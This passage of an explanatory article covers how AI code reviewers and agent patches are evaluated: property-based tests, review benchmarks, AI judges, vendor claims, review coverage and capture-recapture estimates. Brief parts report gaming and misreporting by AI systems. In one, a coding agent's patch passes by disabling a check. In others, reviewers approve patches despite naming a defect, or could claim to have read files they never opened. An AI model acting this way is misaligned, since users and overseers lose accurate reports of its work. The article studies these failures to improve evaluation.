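PatchGuru only handles changes to a single function, and only 48 of the 154 pull requests in RegBench-Py were of this kind. It completed its analysis for 33 of them, 12 of which had caused a regression. PatchGuru with DeepSeek-V3.2 found two of the 12, and ORION also found two. The sample is small, but it suggests that both tools miss many regressions in single-function changes, which readers can't tell from the impressive lists of confirmed bugs.

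### Tests derived from the requirement

A test can also check the requirement directly, without comparing versions. The request says that total refunds may never exceed the charge, and this should hold for any series of refunds. A property-based test states such a rule once and checks it on many generated inputs:

```python
@given(lists(integers(min_value=1, max_value=200)))
def test_total_never_exceeds_charge(amounts):
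    charge = Charge(amount=100, refunded=0)
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            refund(charge, amount)
        except RefundError:
            pass
    assert charge.refunded <= 100
```

The first line uses a testing library to generate lists of whole numbers between 1 and 200. For each list, the test mocks the payment service, attempts the refunds one after another on a charge of 100, and then checks the total. The agent's original code fails on a list such as `[60, 60]`.

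The test misses some errors too. A function that refused every refund would pass it, and so would the agent's `>=` condition, because neither lets the total exceed 100. Comparing the old and new code catches both errors, because the old code accepted a full refund. A team therefore needs to test the intended change and also compare versions to check that other behaviour stayed the same.

*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) derives property-based tests from bug reports. A language model reads the report, works out several inputs that should trigger the bug, and generalises them into a rule for generating more. AutoCodeSherpa runs the test on the unrepaired program and revises the test until every generated input fails for the reason the report describes. It then applies an agent's patch, runs the test again, and rejects the patch if any input still fails.

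Testora treats the old version's result as correct unless the purpose of the change indicates otherwise. AutoCodeSherpa instead starts with an old result that is known to be wrong and uses it to check the test, because a test that passed on the unrepaired program would not be testing for the reported bug.

In one bug report, SymPy returned `f(g(2))` unevaluated instead of calculating 16. A normal test would check only this case, but AutoCodeSherpa's test tried many whole numbers in place of 2, so a patch that worked only for the example would fail it.

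The researchers tried the tool on patches by SpecRover, a coding agent, for 396 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a patch as correct only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a manual check found it equivalent to the developers' fix:

| | Incorrect patches rejected (of 245) | Correct patches wrongly rejected (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 (43%) | 19 (13%) |
| Test by OpenHands | 47 (19%) | 15 (10%) |
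| SpecRover's own test | 29 (12%) | 4 (3%) |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected 43% of the 245 incorrect patches, more than twice as many as either alternative, both of which used tests based on individual examples. Even so, fewer than half of the patches it accepted were correct (132 of 272), compared with 38% of all the patches. The benchmark's tests would have caught some of the incorrect patches, so the 43% is not the share of hidden errors that the tool can find.

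For 53 of the 140 missed patches, the generated test checked only that an error message no longer appeared. A patch could therefore pass by silencing the error while giving a wrong answer. CodeStory's patch to SymPy did this by disabling a check.

In 51 cases, the report described the faulty behaviour but did not specify the exact correct behaviour. In the remaining 36, the patch fixed the reported problem, but the developers' own fix did more than the report required. Those 36 patches arguably achieved the stated purpose, so the tool was right to accept them.

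For 15 of the 19 wrongly rejected patches, the report contained enough information but the language model wrote an incorrect test. For another three, the report described a solution and contained little about the bug, and for the remaining one, it showed the behaviour only in images.

A better model could write fewer incorrect tests and stronger checks than "no error appears", but it could not reliably fill in the 51 incomplete reports, because they omit the expected result.

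## How benchmarks for code reviewers are built and scored

To compare code reviewers, researchers run them on the same pull requests and check their comments against an answer key, a list of defects that the researchers already know about. For the shop's refund change, the key might have a single entry: "The limit ignores earlier refunds." Building and using such a benchmark takes five steps:

1. Choose the pull requests.
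2. Write the answer key.
3. Run each reviewer on every pull request and collect its comments.
4. Decide which comments match an entry in the key.
5. Turn the matches into a score, such as recall, precision or F1.

There is no standard way to build or score benchmarks for code reviewers. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and identifies 18 kinds of task, from deciding which changes to review first to revising code after a review. Nearly 60% of the datasets since language models arrived are about the review itself. The survey also cites an earlier review that counted 457 different metrics in 112 studies. It recommends that benchmarks also run the code, for example to check that it builds and passes its tests.

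### Where the answer key comes from

The main sources of answer keys let in different errors:

| Source of the key | When it would include the refund mistake | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by human reviewers | A reviewer noticed the mistake and commented on it | Errors that reviewers missed or did not mention |
| Bugs that developers fixed later | Somebody noticed the overpayments, and the fix led back to this pull request | Errors that nobody has noticed or fixed yet |
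| Bugs inserted on purpose | The benchmark's makers thought of removing `charge.refunded +` from a correct condition | Errors that the makers did not think of |
| Differences between the submitted and the merged version | The team corrected the condition before merging | Errors that the merged version still contains |

Human comments are easy to collect. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), for example, uses the comments that engineers wrote on 350 pull requests before merging them. But many comments are questions, thanks or matters of taste. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,313 human comments for its benchmark, c-CRAB, and only 595 passed a filter for specific, verifiable problems.

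There may be few human comments to collect on agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined such pull requests in popular repositories. Agents were the only reviewers on 59% of the pull requests that had a recorded review. Fewer than one in five of the 39,122 review comments contained a human's own feedback on the change.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) start from bugs that developers later fixed, as RegBench-Py does. They took bugs from SWE-bench and traced each one to the earlier pull requests that last changed the lines involved in the fix. They kept a bug only if it led to exactly one pull request and a language model judged that a more careful review might have prevented it, which left 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers had to find the bug in that pull request.

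Few entries in such a key are matters of taste, because each records a problem that somebody fixed. But the last pull request to change a line did not necessarily introduce the bug. One of the paper's examples is a crash in Django, a web framework, when a developer removes a database index. An AI reviewer of the traced pull request objected to newer Python syntax "used throughout this PR", including in a file that handles logins. This suggests the pull request was probably a general clean-up that touched the faulty code without causing the fault. A reviewer that reports only newly introduced bugs would then lose a point for not reporting the crash.

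Benchmark makers who insert bugs themselves know exactly where the bugs are. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair rule violations, planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests and left the other five clean. An automatic check had to find each defect in the changed version but not in the version before, which proves that the defect exists and that the pull request introduced it.

However, planted bugs may be easier to find than an agent's misunderstandings. If somebody removes `charge.refunded +` from a correct change, the description and the tests may still show what the code should do. When an agent misreads "total refunds", its description and tests contain the same mistake.

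### Sphinx: checklists from merged code

For Sphinx, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own version of a merged change from a description of that change. The checklists come from comparing this version with the merged code, so reviewers read GPT-4o's version rather than the one a developer submitted.

The benchmark has 500 changes in each of five programming languages, and each change affects a single file. For 450 of the changes in each language, the checklist contains points that a reviewer should raise. The other 50 are bug-free, and the right response is "No comment." Because a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the code, Sphinx resembles the review of agents' work more closely than benchmarks of human pull requests do. But GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent would normally explore the project and run tests before submitting.

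Some differences between the versions are not errors. In a change to Feast, a machine-learning tool, the merged code used a stricter text type, `StrictStr`, for some settings and included explanations of them. GPT-4o used the ordinary type and left out the explanations. The checklist has an entry for each difference, though a reviewer looking for wrong behaviour could reasonably mention neither.

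Sphinx calculates its score like this:

`0.9 × average share of checklist items covered + 0.1 × share of bug-free changes without a suggestion`

Correctly handling the bug-free changes is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a reviewer that never comments scores 10. A reviewer that comments on everything can lose only those 10 points, because false alarms on the other changes don't lower the score.

Among the models without special training, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 34.2 points, and Starcoder scored lowest, with 14.8. Training on Sphinx data raised GPT-4o's score from 29.4 to 41.1. GPT-4o also wrote the changes and the checklists, so some of this improvement may come from learning what its own checklists usually contain. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

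### MCR-Bench: defects over several rounds

Authors often revise a change after the first comments, and the reviewer has to review it again. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,269 merged pull requests with 2 to 10 rounds of review.

A language model extracted the defects that human reviewers raised in each round and merged entries about the same defect. It then labelled each defect as new, open, resolved or reopened. In the refund change, the missing total might be new in round 1, still open in round 2 because the author only reworded the error message, and resolved in round 3.

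The researchers repeated this process three times and kept only pull requests for which all three results agreed. At least two developers then checked each one. The researchers also removed pull requests that later turned out to have introduced a bug. This leaves fewer defects missing from the answer key, but it also removes changes in which human reviewers missed something, where an AI reviewer could have helped most.

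Seven models reviewed the changes:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.579 | 0.630 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.622 | 0.561 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.621 | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.625 | 0.455 | 0.490 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.596 | 0.442 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.357 |

Combining Claude Haiku 4.5's precision and recall gives an F1 of 0.603. The published figure is lower, probably because it is the average of the F1 scores for each task.

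These scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect semantic errors in particular, because only about 35% of the known defects concern how the program behaves or performs. The rest concern things like names, comments, layout, code structure and missing tests. On average, the models found 50% of the logic errors, but they had access to the earlier discussion, in which human reviewers had already described some of the defects.

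Later rounds were harder. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell from 0.65 in round 2 to 0.29 in round 10, though few pull requests had that many rounds. Of the false alarms, 32.5% came from confusing old and current versions of the code, so that the model reported a defect the author had already fixed, and 27.8% came from presenting a suggestion or a guess as a defect.

### Tests instead of a written key

c-CRAB replaces the written key with tests. For each human comment, GPT-5.2 wrote a test that fails on the submitted code and passes on the corrected code. To score a reviewer, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues give its comments to a coding agent, let the agent revise the change, and run the test. For the refund change, a test with two refunds of 60 would pass only if the review had led the agent to correct the limit.

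With this method, nobody has to decide whether two comments mean the same thing. But only 42 of the 234 tests check behaviour by running the code under review. The other 192 inspect its text or structure, so they can reject a valid solution, as some SWE-bench tests do.

They can also deny a reviewer credit for a defect it found. In PostHog, an analytics program, a human reviewer objected to a text field with a limit of 200 characters and asked for a `TextField`, which has none. Claude Code pointed out the same problem but suggested a higher limit. It got no credit because the test looks for `TextField` in the source code. The researchers defend this result by arguing that a higher limit does not remove the underlying problem. That is a fair criticism of the fix, but Claude Code had still found the defect.

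| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code | Passed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 20.1% |

Claude Code clearly leads on the whole benchmark, but on the tests that run the code, it ties with Codex, which wrote only a quarter as many comments. Together, the four tools passed 41.5% of all tests. Human reviewers score 100% because the researchers discarded every human comment that did not lead the coding agent to a passing solution when they built the benchmark.

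### Matching by an AI judge

Many older benchmarks measured how closely the wording of a review comment matched a human's. This works badly because people can describe the same fault in different words. In an example from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, a human and Codex both warned that the input `[1]` would cause an exception, but their comments scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences.

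Many newer benchmarks have a language model judge whether a comment identifies a known defect. Zheng and colleagues compared several measures with the verdicts of experienced developers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. BLEU-4 scored 0.27 and their best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 0.73.

For CR-Bench, three experts sorted 60 comments into those that identified the known defect, those that were useful in another way, and noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the experts' majority label on 28.3% of the comments, mostly by classing comments that identified the known defect as ordinary suggestions. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with each pair giving the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments.

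Pereira and colleagues then had three models judge the same set of comments by GPT-5-mini:

| Judge | Known defects found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9% | 95.5% |

The judges gave similar results for known defects, where they could compare each comment with a description of the bug. They differed greatly on usefulness, probably because the judging prompt doesn't include the code under review, so a judge cannot check whether a comment about anything other than the known defect is correct.

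The paper advises comparing reviewers only under the same judge, but the ranking can still depend on which judge is used. In one comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.2 was scored as catching 32.2% of the known defects and GPT-5-mini 28.2%. When GPT-5.4 judged the same comments, GPT-5-mini ranked higher, with 37.4% against 34.5% for GPT-5.2.

### Splitting and merging findings

Scores also depend on what counts as one finding. Suppose a reviewer makes two correct comments and two false ones, so its precision is 50%. It could raise its precision to 67% without finding anything new. It could split one correct comment into three, so that four of its six comments are correct, or combine the two false comments into one, so that two of its three are correct.

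The same applies to entries in the key. Sphinx prompts the model to divide each review comment into the smallest possible steps. The refund mistake could become three checklist items: read the recorded total, add the new amount to it, and test a second refund. If a reviewer writes "the limit ignores earlier refunds", the judge might give it credit for one item or all three.

### How willingness to comment affects the score

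CR-Bench counts a defect as found if at least one comment identifies it, so an extra comment can raise this score but never lower it. Pereira and colleagues also had four models reread their reviews to look for missed bugs, with instructions to keep doubtful findings. All four then found 3 to 13 percentage points more of the known defects, depending on the model and the judge. GPT-5.2 wrote about nine comments per pull request with this second pass.

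The two best systems found about a third of the known defects. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although the judges rated an average of 78% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at usefulness would not have noticed how few of the known defects the tool found.

A reviewer that comments a lot has more chances to get credit by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated comments, and its errors are independent. A reviewer that misses the defect but makes two unrelated comments would get credit about 4% of the time, and one that makes nine would get credit about 17% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to count false alarms or limit every reviewer to a similar number of comments.

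### Benchmarks from companies that sell reviewers

In *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a post for CodeRabbit, which itself sells an AI reviewer, Nakatsugawa (2026) observes that companies selling these tools also publish benchmarks, and that their own tools always come first in them. The figures may still be accurate, but a company that chooses the pull requests, the answer key and the scoring rule can favour its own product in many ways, even unintentionally.

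Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, another seller's page, describes two benchmarks. Greptile's has one known bug in each pull request and measures how often a tool catches it, so unrelated false alarms do not lower the score. Augment added more known problems to Greptile's set and measured both precision and recall, and its own product ranked first.

Martian, a research lab, runs a benchmark that several sellers of code review tools cite as independent. One part tests every tool on the same 50 pull requests, with an answer key of 173 expected comments. The other part follows public projects to see which AI comments developers act on. According to CodeRabbit, Martian has published its method and code, so others can check them.

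The test set itself may not be independent of the sellers. Qodo says that the method for the 50 pull requests came from its competitors and that people inserted the bugs by hand. Kilo describes the same set as curated pull requests with human-verified issues. Both descriptions can be true, but a buyer would need to know whether the bugs were real or planted.

More than one seller can also claim first place. Nakatsugawa reports that CodeRabbit had the highest recall and F1, while Baz claims the highest precision. Both claims can be true, because tools often lose recall when they gain precision.

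CodeAnt AI defines "precision" as the share of comments that lead to a code change, which is close to OpenAI's measure for its own reviewer. This is not the same as the share of comments that are correct, because developers sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The tools also work in different repositories, and some projects may act on more comments than others.

CR-Bench and c-CRAB mostly test third-party models and tools, and report that even the best found only about a third of the known defects. Their answer keys have faults too, but the papers describe how the researchers built them and where they may be wrong.

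### Comparing two versions of a reviewer

These benchmarks work well for comparing different reviewers, or old and new versions of one reviewer, on the same known defects. An unfair entry in the answer key matters less when comparing two versions, because it usually affects both.

Suppose a reviewer found 57 of CR-Bench's 174 known defects before an update and finds only 45 after it. If it now misses 14 that it used to find and finds 2 that it used to miss, it has very likely become worse. If it has lost 40 and gained 28, the difference could easily be chance, and the team should run both versions several more times. The team also has to use the same judge and prompt throughout, because a stricter judge would make an unchanged reviewer look worse.

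If a new model was trained on the bugs and fixes in a public benchmark, the reviewer could keep its score while getting worse at unfamiliar code. A team can check for this by also testing each version on past bugs from its own private repositories, along with some clean changes to see whether false alarms have increased.

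## Why a benchmark score does not measure review coverage

A benchmark can show which of two reviewers found more of the defects in its answer key. But a team that receives a review with no comments needs to know how much of the change the reviewer checked, which the score doesn't measure.

Benchmarks measure recall on known defects, which is the share of the defects listed in a benchmark's answer key that a reviewer finds. Recall on all defects is the share found of all real defects, including those nobody has recorded. Review coverage is the share of a change's requirements and edited parts that the reviewer examined for each relevant kind of error. This is a working definition, since the field has no established measure of coverage, and two people could reasonably divide the same change into different parts.

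Suppose a set of pull requests contains 200 real defects, and the answer key lists 80 of them. A reviewer makes 90 reports. These reports identify 60 of the 80 listed defects and 18 of the 120 unlisted ones, and the remaining 12 are wrong.

| | Measured with the key | With all 200 defects known |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60 of 80 (75%) | 78 of 200 (39%) |
| Precision | 60 of 90 (67%) | 78 of 90 (87%) |

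The incomplete key makes the reviewer look better at finding defects and less accurate than it is. Its measured recall is too high because it found 75% of the listed defects but only 15% of the unlisted ones. If it had found 75% of both, the gaps in the key would not have distorted its recall. The size of the error in recall therefore depends on how the listed defects differ from the unlisted ones.

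Neither version of recall measures coverage. The reviewer may have examined every part of every change and failed to recognise 122 defects, or it may have read half of the files well and never opened the others.

### What a silent review can mean

A reviewer that makes no comment on a file may have checked it thoroughly and found nothing, looked for the wrong kind of error, skipped the file, or noticed a problem and decided not to report it. A benchmark counts all four as a miss if the file contains a known defect and as a success if the file is correct.

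*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tests how well weaker models can review stronger coding agents. In two of its sets of cases, every submission is either a correct patch or has no code changes. A reviewer could get all of these cases right by checking whether the diff is empty. The paper reports each group of cases separately, so these easy cases cannot raise the results on the harder ones.

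Some reviewers notice a problem and still approve the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines Claude 5.5 models' reviews of patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern but approved the patch anyway. In another 21 it only hedged, and in 106 it raised no concern. A benchmark that records only the verdict would score all 290 the same.

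A model that described the defect but passed the patch may have treated the issue as not requiring the behaviour in question, though the researchers did not check how often this happened. The 106 reviews that raised no concern are even harder to interpret, because a careful reading that missed the defect looks the same as a superficial one.

A survey by Khan and colleagues counted 14 datasets from the years before language models that test how well a tool understands and analyses code changes, and only one since. Most newer benchmarks score the finished review instead. The survey recommends adding tests of separate skills, such as working out which other code a change affects.

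### The defects that answer keys leave out

Some kinds of defects are more likely than others to go unlisted. Many semantic errors, such as the renamed field in the shop's mock or the misread refund limit, are hard to find without the real service's documentation or the original request. Many benchmarks provide neither, so their makers either leave such errors out or never learn about them.

Pereira and colleagues deliberately excluded such errors from CR-Bench, using a language model to filter out bugs that required outside context. This is fair to the reviewers being tested, which would otherwise lose points for information they never had. But a high score on the remaining bugs is weak evidence that a reviewer can catch errors like the altered mock. The researchers also acknowledge that the filter may have removed defects that a human reviewer could have caught.

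A benchmark can also supply the request without testing whether the reviewer uses it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. GPT-5.4 found an average of 38.4% of the errors with the original request and 39.8% without it. If removing the request barely changes the score, the score can't show whether the reviewer compared the work with the request.

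Keys based on human comments have a different gap, because they contain only what people choose to comment on. This is how Zheng and colleagues classified the defects that human reviewers raised in MCR-Bench:

| What the comment was about | Share |
|---|---|
| Names, code comments, documentation and the wording of messages | 24.8% |
| How the code is organised, or a different way to write it | 21.4% |
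| Logic | 13.4% |
| Layout and style | 10.3% |
| Missing tests | 9.0% |
| Other functional problems, such as missing checks, interfaces and performance | 21.2% |

A reviewer that missed every logic error could still reach a recall of about 87% on this mix of defects. The researchers classed 22.3% of the defects as trivial, such as a misspelling, and only 0.9% as critical.

The qualities that keep a defect out of a benchmark's answer key may also make it hard for an AI reviewer to find. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports a survey in which practitioners found most bugs in model-written code easy to diagnose, except for misinterpretations and missed corner cases. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues attribute 22.3% of the defects that models missed to a failure to reason about meaning or specifications, and another 23.4% to connections between distant parts of the code.

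The best systems found about a third of the defects in CR-Bench, all of which had got past human review. On MCR-Bench, where human reviewers had reported every defect, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63%. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the source of the defects probably explains only part of the gap. Still, a company could truthfully advertise either kind of figure as its review tool's recall.

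### Inserted and natural bugs

When benchmark makers insert bugs themselves, the result depends on how closely those bugs resemble real ones, which software engineers have disagreed about for decades. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, cites an earlier objection that it is difficult to insert bugs similar to natural ones, and that inserted bugs are much easier to find.

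*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, found instead that inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than ChatGPT's own bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and were also asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Human raters had already pointed out the ChatGPT bugs used for comparison.

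The contractors' bugs were skewed toward difficult ones because the contractors tried to make them hard to find. The natural bugs were skewed toward easier ones because a bug entered the comparison set only if somebody had already found it. Nobody knows how difficult the natural bugs missed by the raters were.

How the critics compared also depended on the choice of set. The study's model, CriticGPT, was trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. One version missed far fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but on the code with natural bugs its reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, apparently because it made fewer and more cautious comments. The two results use different measures, and ChatGPT had received more training overall, so they do not establish that the ranking reversed. Still, a team that saw only the first result would have expected CriticGPT to do clearly better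 on both sets.

McAleese and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that inserted bugs differ from natural model errors. Their code samples were also short and came without a repository, so they do not closely resemble today's pull requests.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* creates its synthetic cases by deleting an import that the code uses, the working code behind an interface, or one branch of a program that still runs without it. Of these, the missing branch most realistically imitates a semantic error, but as with other planted bugs, the description and tests probably still fit the correct program.

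### Correct reports that count as false alarms

Most benchmarks give a reviewer no recall credit for reporting a real defect that is missing from the answer key, and some penalise the report. Pereira and colleagues list one known defect per pull request and acknowledge that there may be others. They count a correct report of another defect only as a "valid suggestion", the same category as advice on style. In Song's experiment, such a report counts as a false positive.

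A study by McAleese and colleagues gives some idea of how much an initial human check can miss. They had CriticGPT review training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, another person rechecked the answer with CriticGPT's comments. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without comments, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

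Most of these answers were not code, and the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Its comments may also have convinced some people that unimportant problems mattered. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many answers one person had approved contained faults that another could recognise once shown them.

Having people check every report that doesn't match the key and add the real defects to it would correct the measured precision but not the recall. In the example with 200 defects, the reviewer's measured precision would become 87%, which is correct. But the key would grow by only the 18 defects that this reviewer had found, so the reviewer's measured recall would rise from 75% to 80% (78 of 98), further from the true 39%. Adding defects that several different reviewers found would reduce this bias, but the key would still lack the defects they all missed.

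### Results by type of error

An overall score can hide large differences between types of error. On MCR-Bench, DeepSeek V3.2 has a clear lead over Qwen3 Max in overall recall, but not on most of the defects that affect how a program behaves:

| Type of known defect | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| Layout and style | 43.8% | 20.3% |
| Organisation of the code | 41.7% | 25.8% |
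| Logic | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Missing checks | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| Interfaces | 37.0% | 42.1% |
| Variables, resources and state | 40.8% | 47.4% |

DeepSeek's overall lead comes largely from finding more problems of style and organisation, so a team that wants to catch semantic errors has little reason to prefer it. Qwen3 Max's unusually low recall on C# code, 14% compared with 37 to 41% on the other languages, also lowers its overall figure.

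Reporting results for each type of defect can also show an improvement that is not apparent in the total. When Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reread its reviews, it found slightly more known defects overall, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of compatibility defects it found, however, rose from 12.8% to 43.6%. That group may contain as few as 13 defects, so a few of them could account for the change.

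A team can plant errors to get enough cases of each type. Song put one error of each of five types into every piece of work. Given the original request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors and 53% of the contradictions, but only 21% of the missing functionality. These percentages cover tutorials and scripts as well as code, though, and the program that matched comments to errors could count an error as found when a comment named the right line but didn't identify the error.

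For semantic errors in particular, a team could plant errors like these in copies of its own past changes:

- Remove `charge.refunded +` from the condition, and rewrite the description and tests to match the misreading.
- Rename a field in both the code and the mock.
- Replace a test's expected value with the output of a faulty version.
- Fix one caller of a function and leave another unfixed.

The reviewer needs the same material that it would have in real use, including the original request.

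The main weakness of this method is small sample size. A reviewer that finds four out of five planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Several errors planted in the same change also provide less information than the same number planted in different changes, because a reviewer that misunderstands the change may miss them all. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) withdraws its result on planted defects after correcting for clustered data, and names low statistical power as its remaining weakness.

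### A record of what the reviewer examined

The measures so far all infer the quality of a review from its findings. A team can get closer to coverage by making the reviewer list what it checked and how. For the second version of the refund function, in which the agent renamed a field in the mock, the record might look like this:

| Part of the change | Possible error | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
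| Limit on total refunds | A second refund of 60 still succeeds | Ran two refunds of 60 with the changed mock, and the second failed |
| Full refunds | A refund of 100 now fails | Ran it, and it succeeded |
| Renamed field in the mock | The real service uses another name | Not checked, because the service's documentation was not available |
| Other calls to `send_refund` | They bypass the limit | Found one call in the order-cancelling code but did not read it |

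The reviewer completed two of the four checks, so its coverage is 50%. The table is more useful than that figure because it shows a person where to look next. Its first row also shows that the reviewer tested the limit with the changed mock, so the test could not have exposed the renamed field. With only a silent review, the person would not know that two checks were incomplete or that this test could not reveal the error.

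AI reviewers can provide this kind of evidence when they find something wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction, either an input with its output or a command with its result. It is harder to provide evidence that part of the change is correct, because one successful input leaves the others untested.

A review record can also be inaccurate, because a model can claim to have read a file that it never opened. It is better to take the list of opened files and executed commands from the system's log, though opening a file doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it. The list of things to check can also be incomplete. If nobody thought of simultaneous refunds, a reviewer could check every row, reach full coverage, and still miss that both payments go through.

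If companies started to reward high coverage, reviewers could also raise their coverage figure by splitting a change into many easy checks. A team can guard against this by setting the list of checks before the review starts and repeating a few of the reported checks by hand.

### Defects that reach production

A team can also count the defects that pass review and cause trouble later. This count measures what the team ultimately cares about, and it includes types of error that no benchmark maker thought of.

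The count arrives late, however, and includes only the defects that somebody notices. A customer who is refunded 120 for a purchase of 100, for example, has little reason to report the error. The number of reported bugs also depends on how many people use the program, so a month with few reports may reflect low usage more than careful review. The team also has to trace each bug to the change that caused it, which even researchers can't do reliably, as the Django example in CR-Bench suggests.

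For some requirements, a program can search the production data for violations. Every night, the shop could list each charge whose refunds exceed its amount, which would reveal the overpayments within a day even if nobody complained. The same approach works for other rules that a query can express, such as "no ordinary user may create a reserved tag", but not for a feature that the agent forgot to build.

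To compare two reviewers this way, the team would have to assign similar changes to each at random. If the team gave the better reviewer all the risky changes, more defects might escape from that reviewer's changes than from the other's.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Two independent reviews of the same changes can give a rough estimate of how many defects both reviewers missed. The method comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates how large the whole population is. In code review, the defects that the first reviewer finds are the marked ones:

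`estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both`

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 real defects and reviewer B finds 24, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 30 defects, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all defects, then its 24 imply a total of 60. Together the reviewers found 42 different defects, so they missed an estimated 18.

Now suppose that the reviewers think alike and have 18 defects in common. B appears to find 60% of all defects, and the estimate falls:

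| | 12 in common | 18 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different defects found | 42 | 36 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated unseen | 18 | 4 |

In the second case, the reviewers found fewer defects, but the formula makes the code look much safer. The formula assumes that reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Reviewers usually find the same obvious defects, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated number of defects too low.

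Briand and colleagues tested more advanced methods related to this formula on data from NASA professionals, who had searched requirements documents for defects the researchers already knew about. With fewer than four inspectors, they found no method accurate enough, and the methods could substantially underestimate the number of defects. With four or more, they recommend a method that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

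*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. It proposes correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues), found that most evaluations recommended the method that Briand and colleagues recommended, but that the field still needed experience from practice.

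Those inspectors were people. Running four AI reviewers costs little, but four runs of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors. Song's experiment can be used to check the simple formula on AI reviewers, because the number of planted errors is known. In one comparison, a new session of the Claude model that had written the material found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 102 errors from these counts, which would leave 17 that neither reviewer found. There were actually 150 planted errors, and neither reviewer found 65 of them.

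Two reviews by the same Claude model found 64 errors between them, and applying the formula to the published counts would give an estimated total below 80. This fits the expectation that similar reviewers make the estimate worse. A program did the matching and nobody checked it by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The formula's estimate also becomes unstable when the overlap is small. On the 400 pull requests that Le-Cong and colleagues used to compare two testing tools, PatchGuru gave 24 correct warnings and Testora gave 7, with 2 in common. The formula would estimate 84 problems, but one more shared warning would lower the estimate to 56, and one fewer would raise it to 168. The tools also look for partly different kinds of error, which reduces the overlap and can make the estimate too high.

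Before using the formula, a team has to check that the reports are correct, because two reviewers can report the same false alarm. The estimate still leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have found. For example, if neither can see what the payment service returns, the overlap between their reports can't be used to estimate how many mocks are wrong.

### When a benchmark ranking carries over

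An incomplete benchmark is often good enough for choosing a reviewer, since it omits the same defects for every reviewer. But this depends on whether the reviewers that do better on the listed defects also do better on the omitted ones.

In the example with 200 defects, the first reviewer found 60 of the 80 listed defects and 18 of the 120 unlisted ones. Suppose that a second reviewer finds 52 and 48. The benchmark puts the first reviewer ahead, 75% to 65%, although the second finds 100 defects in total and the first only 78. Since the key contains 40% of all the defects, the total recall is:

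`0.4 × recall on listed defects + 0.6 × recall on unlisted defects`

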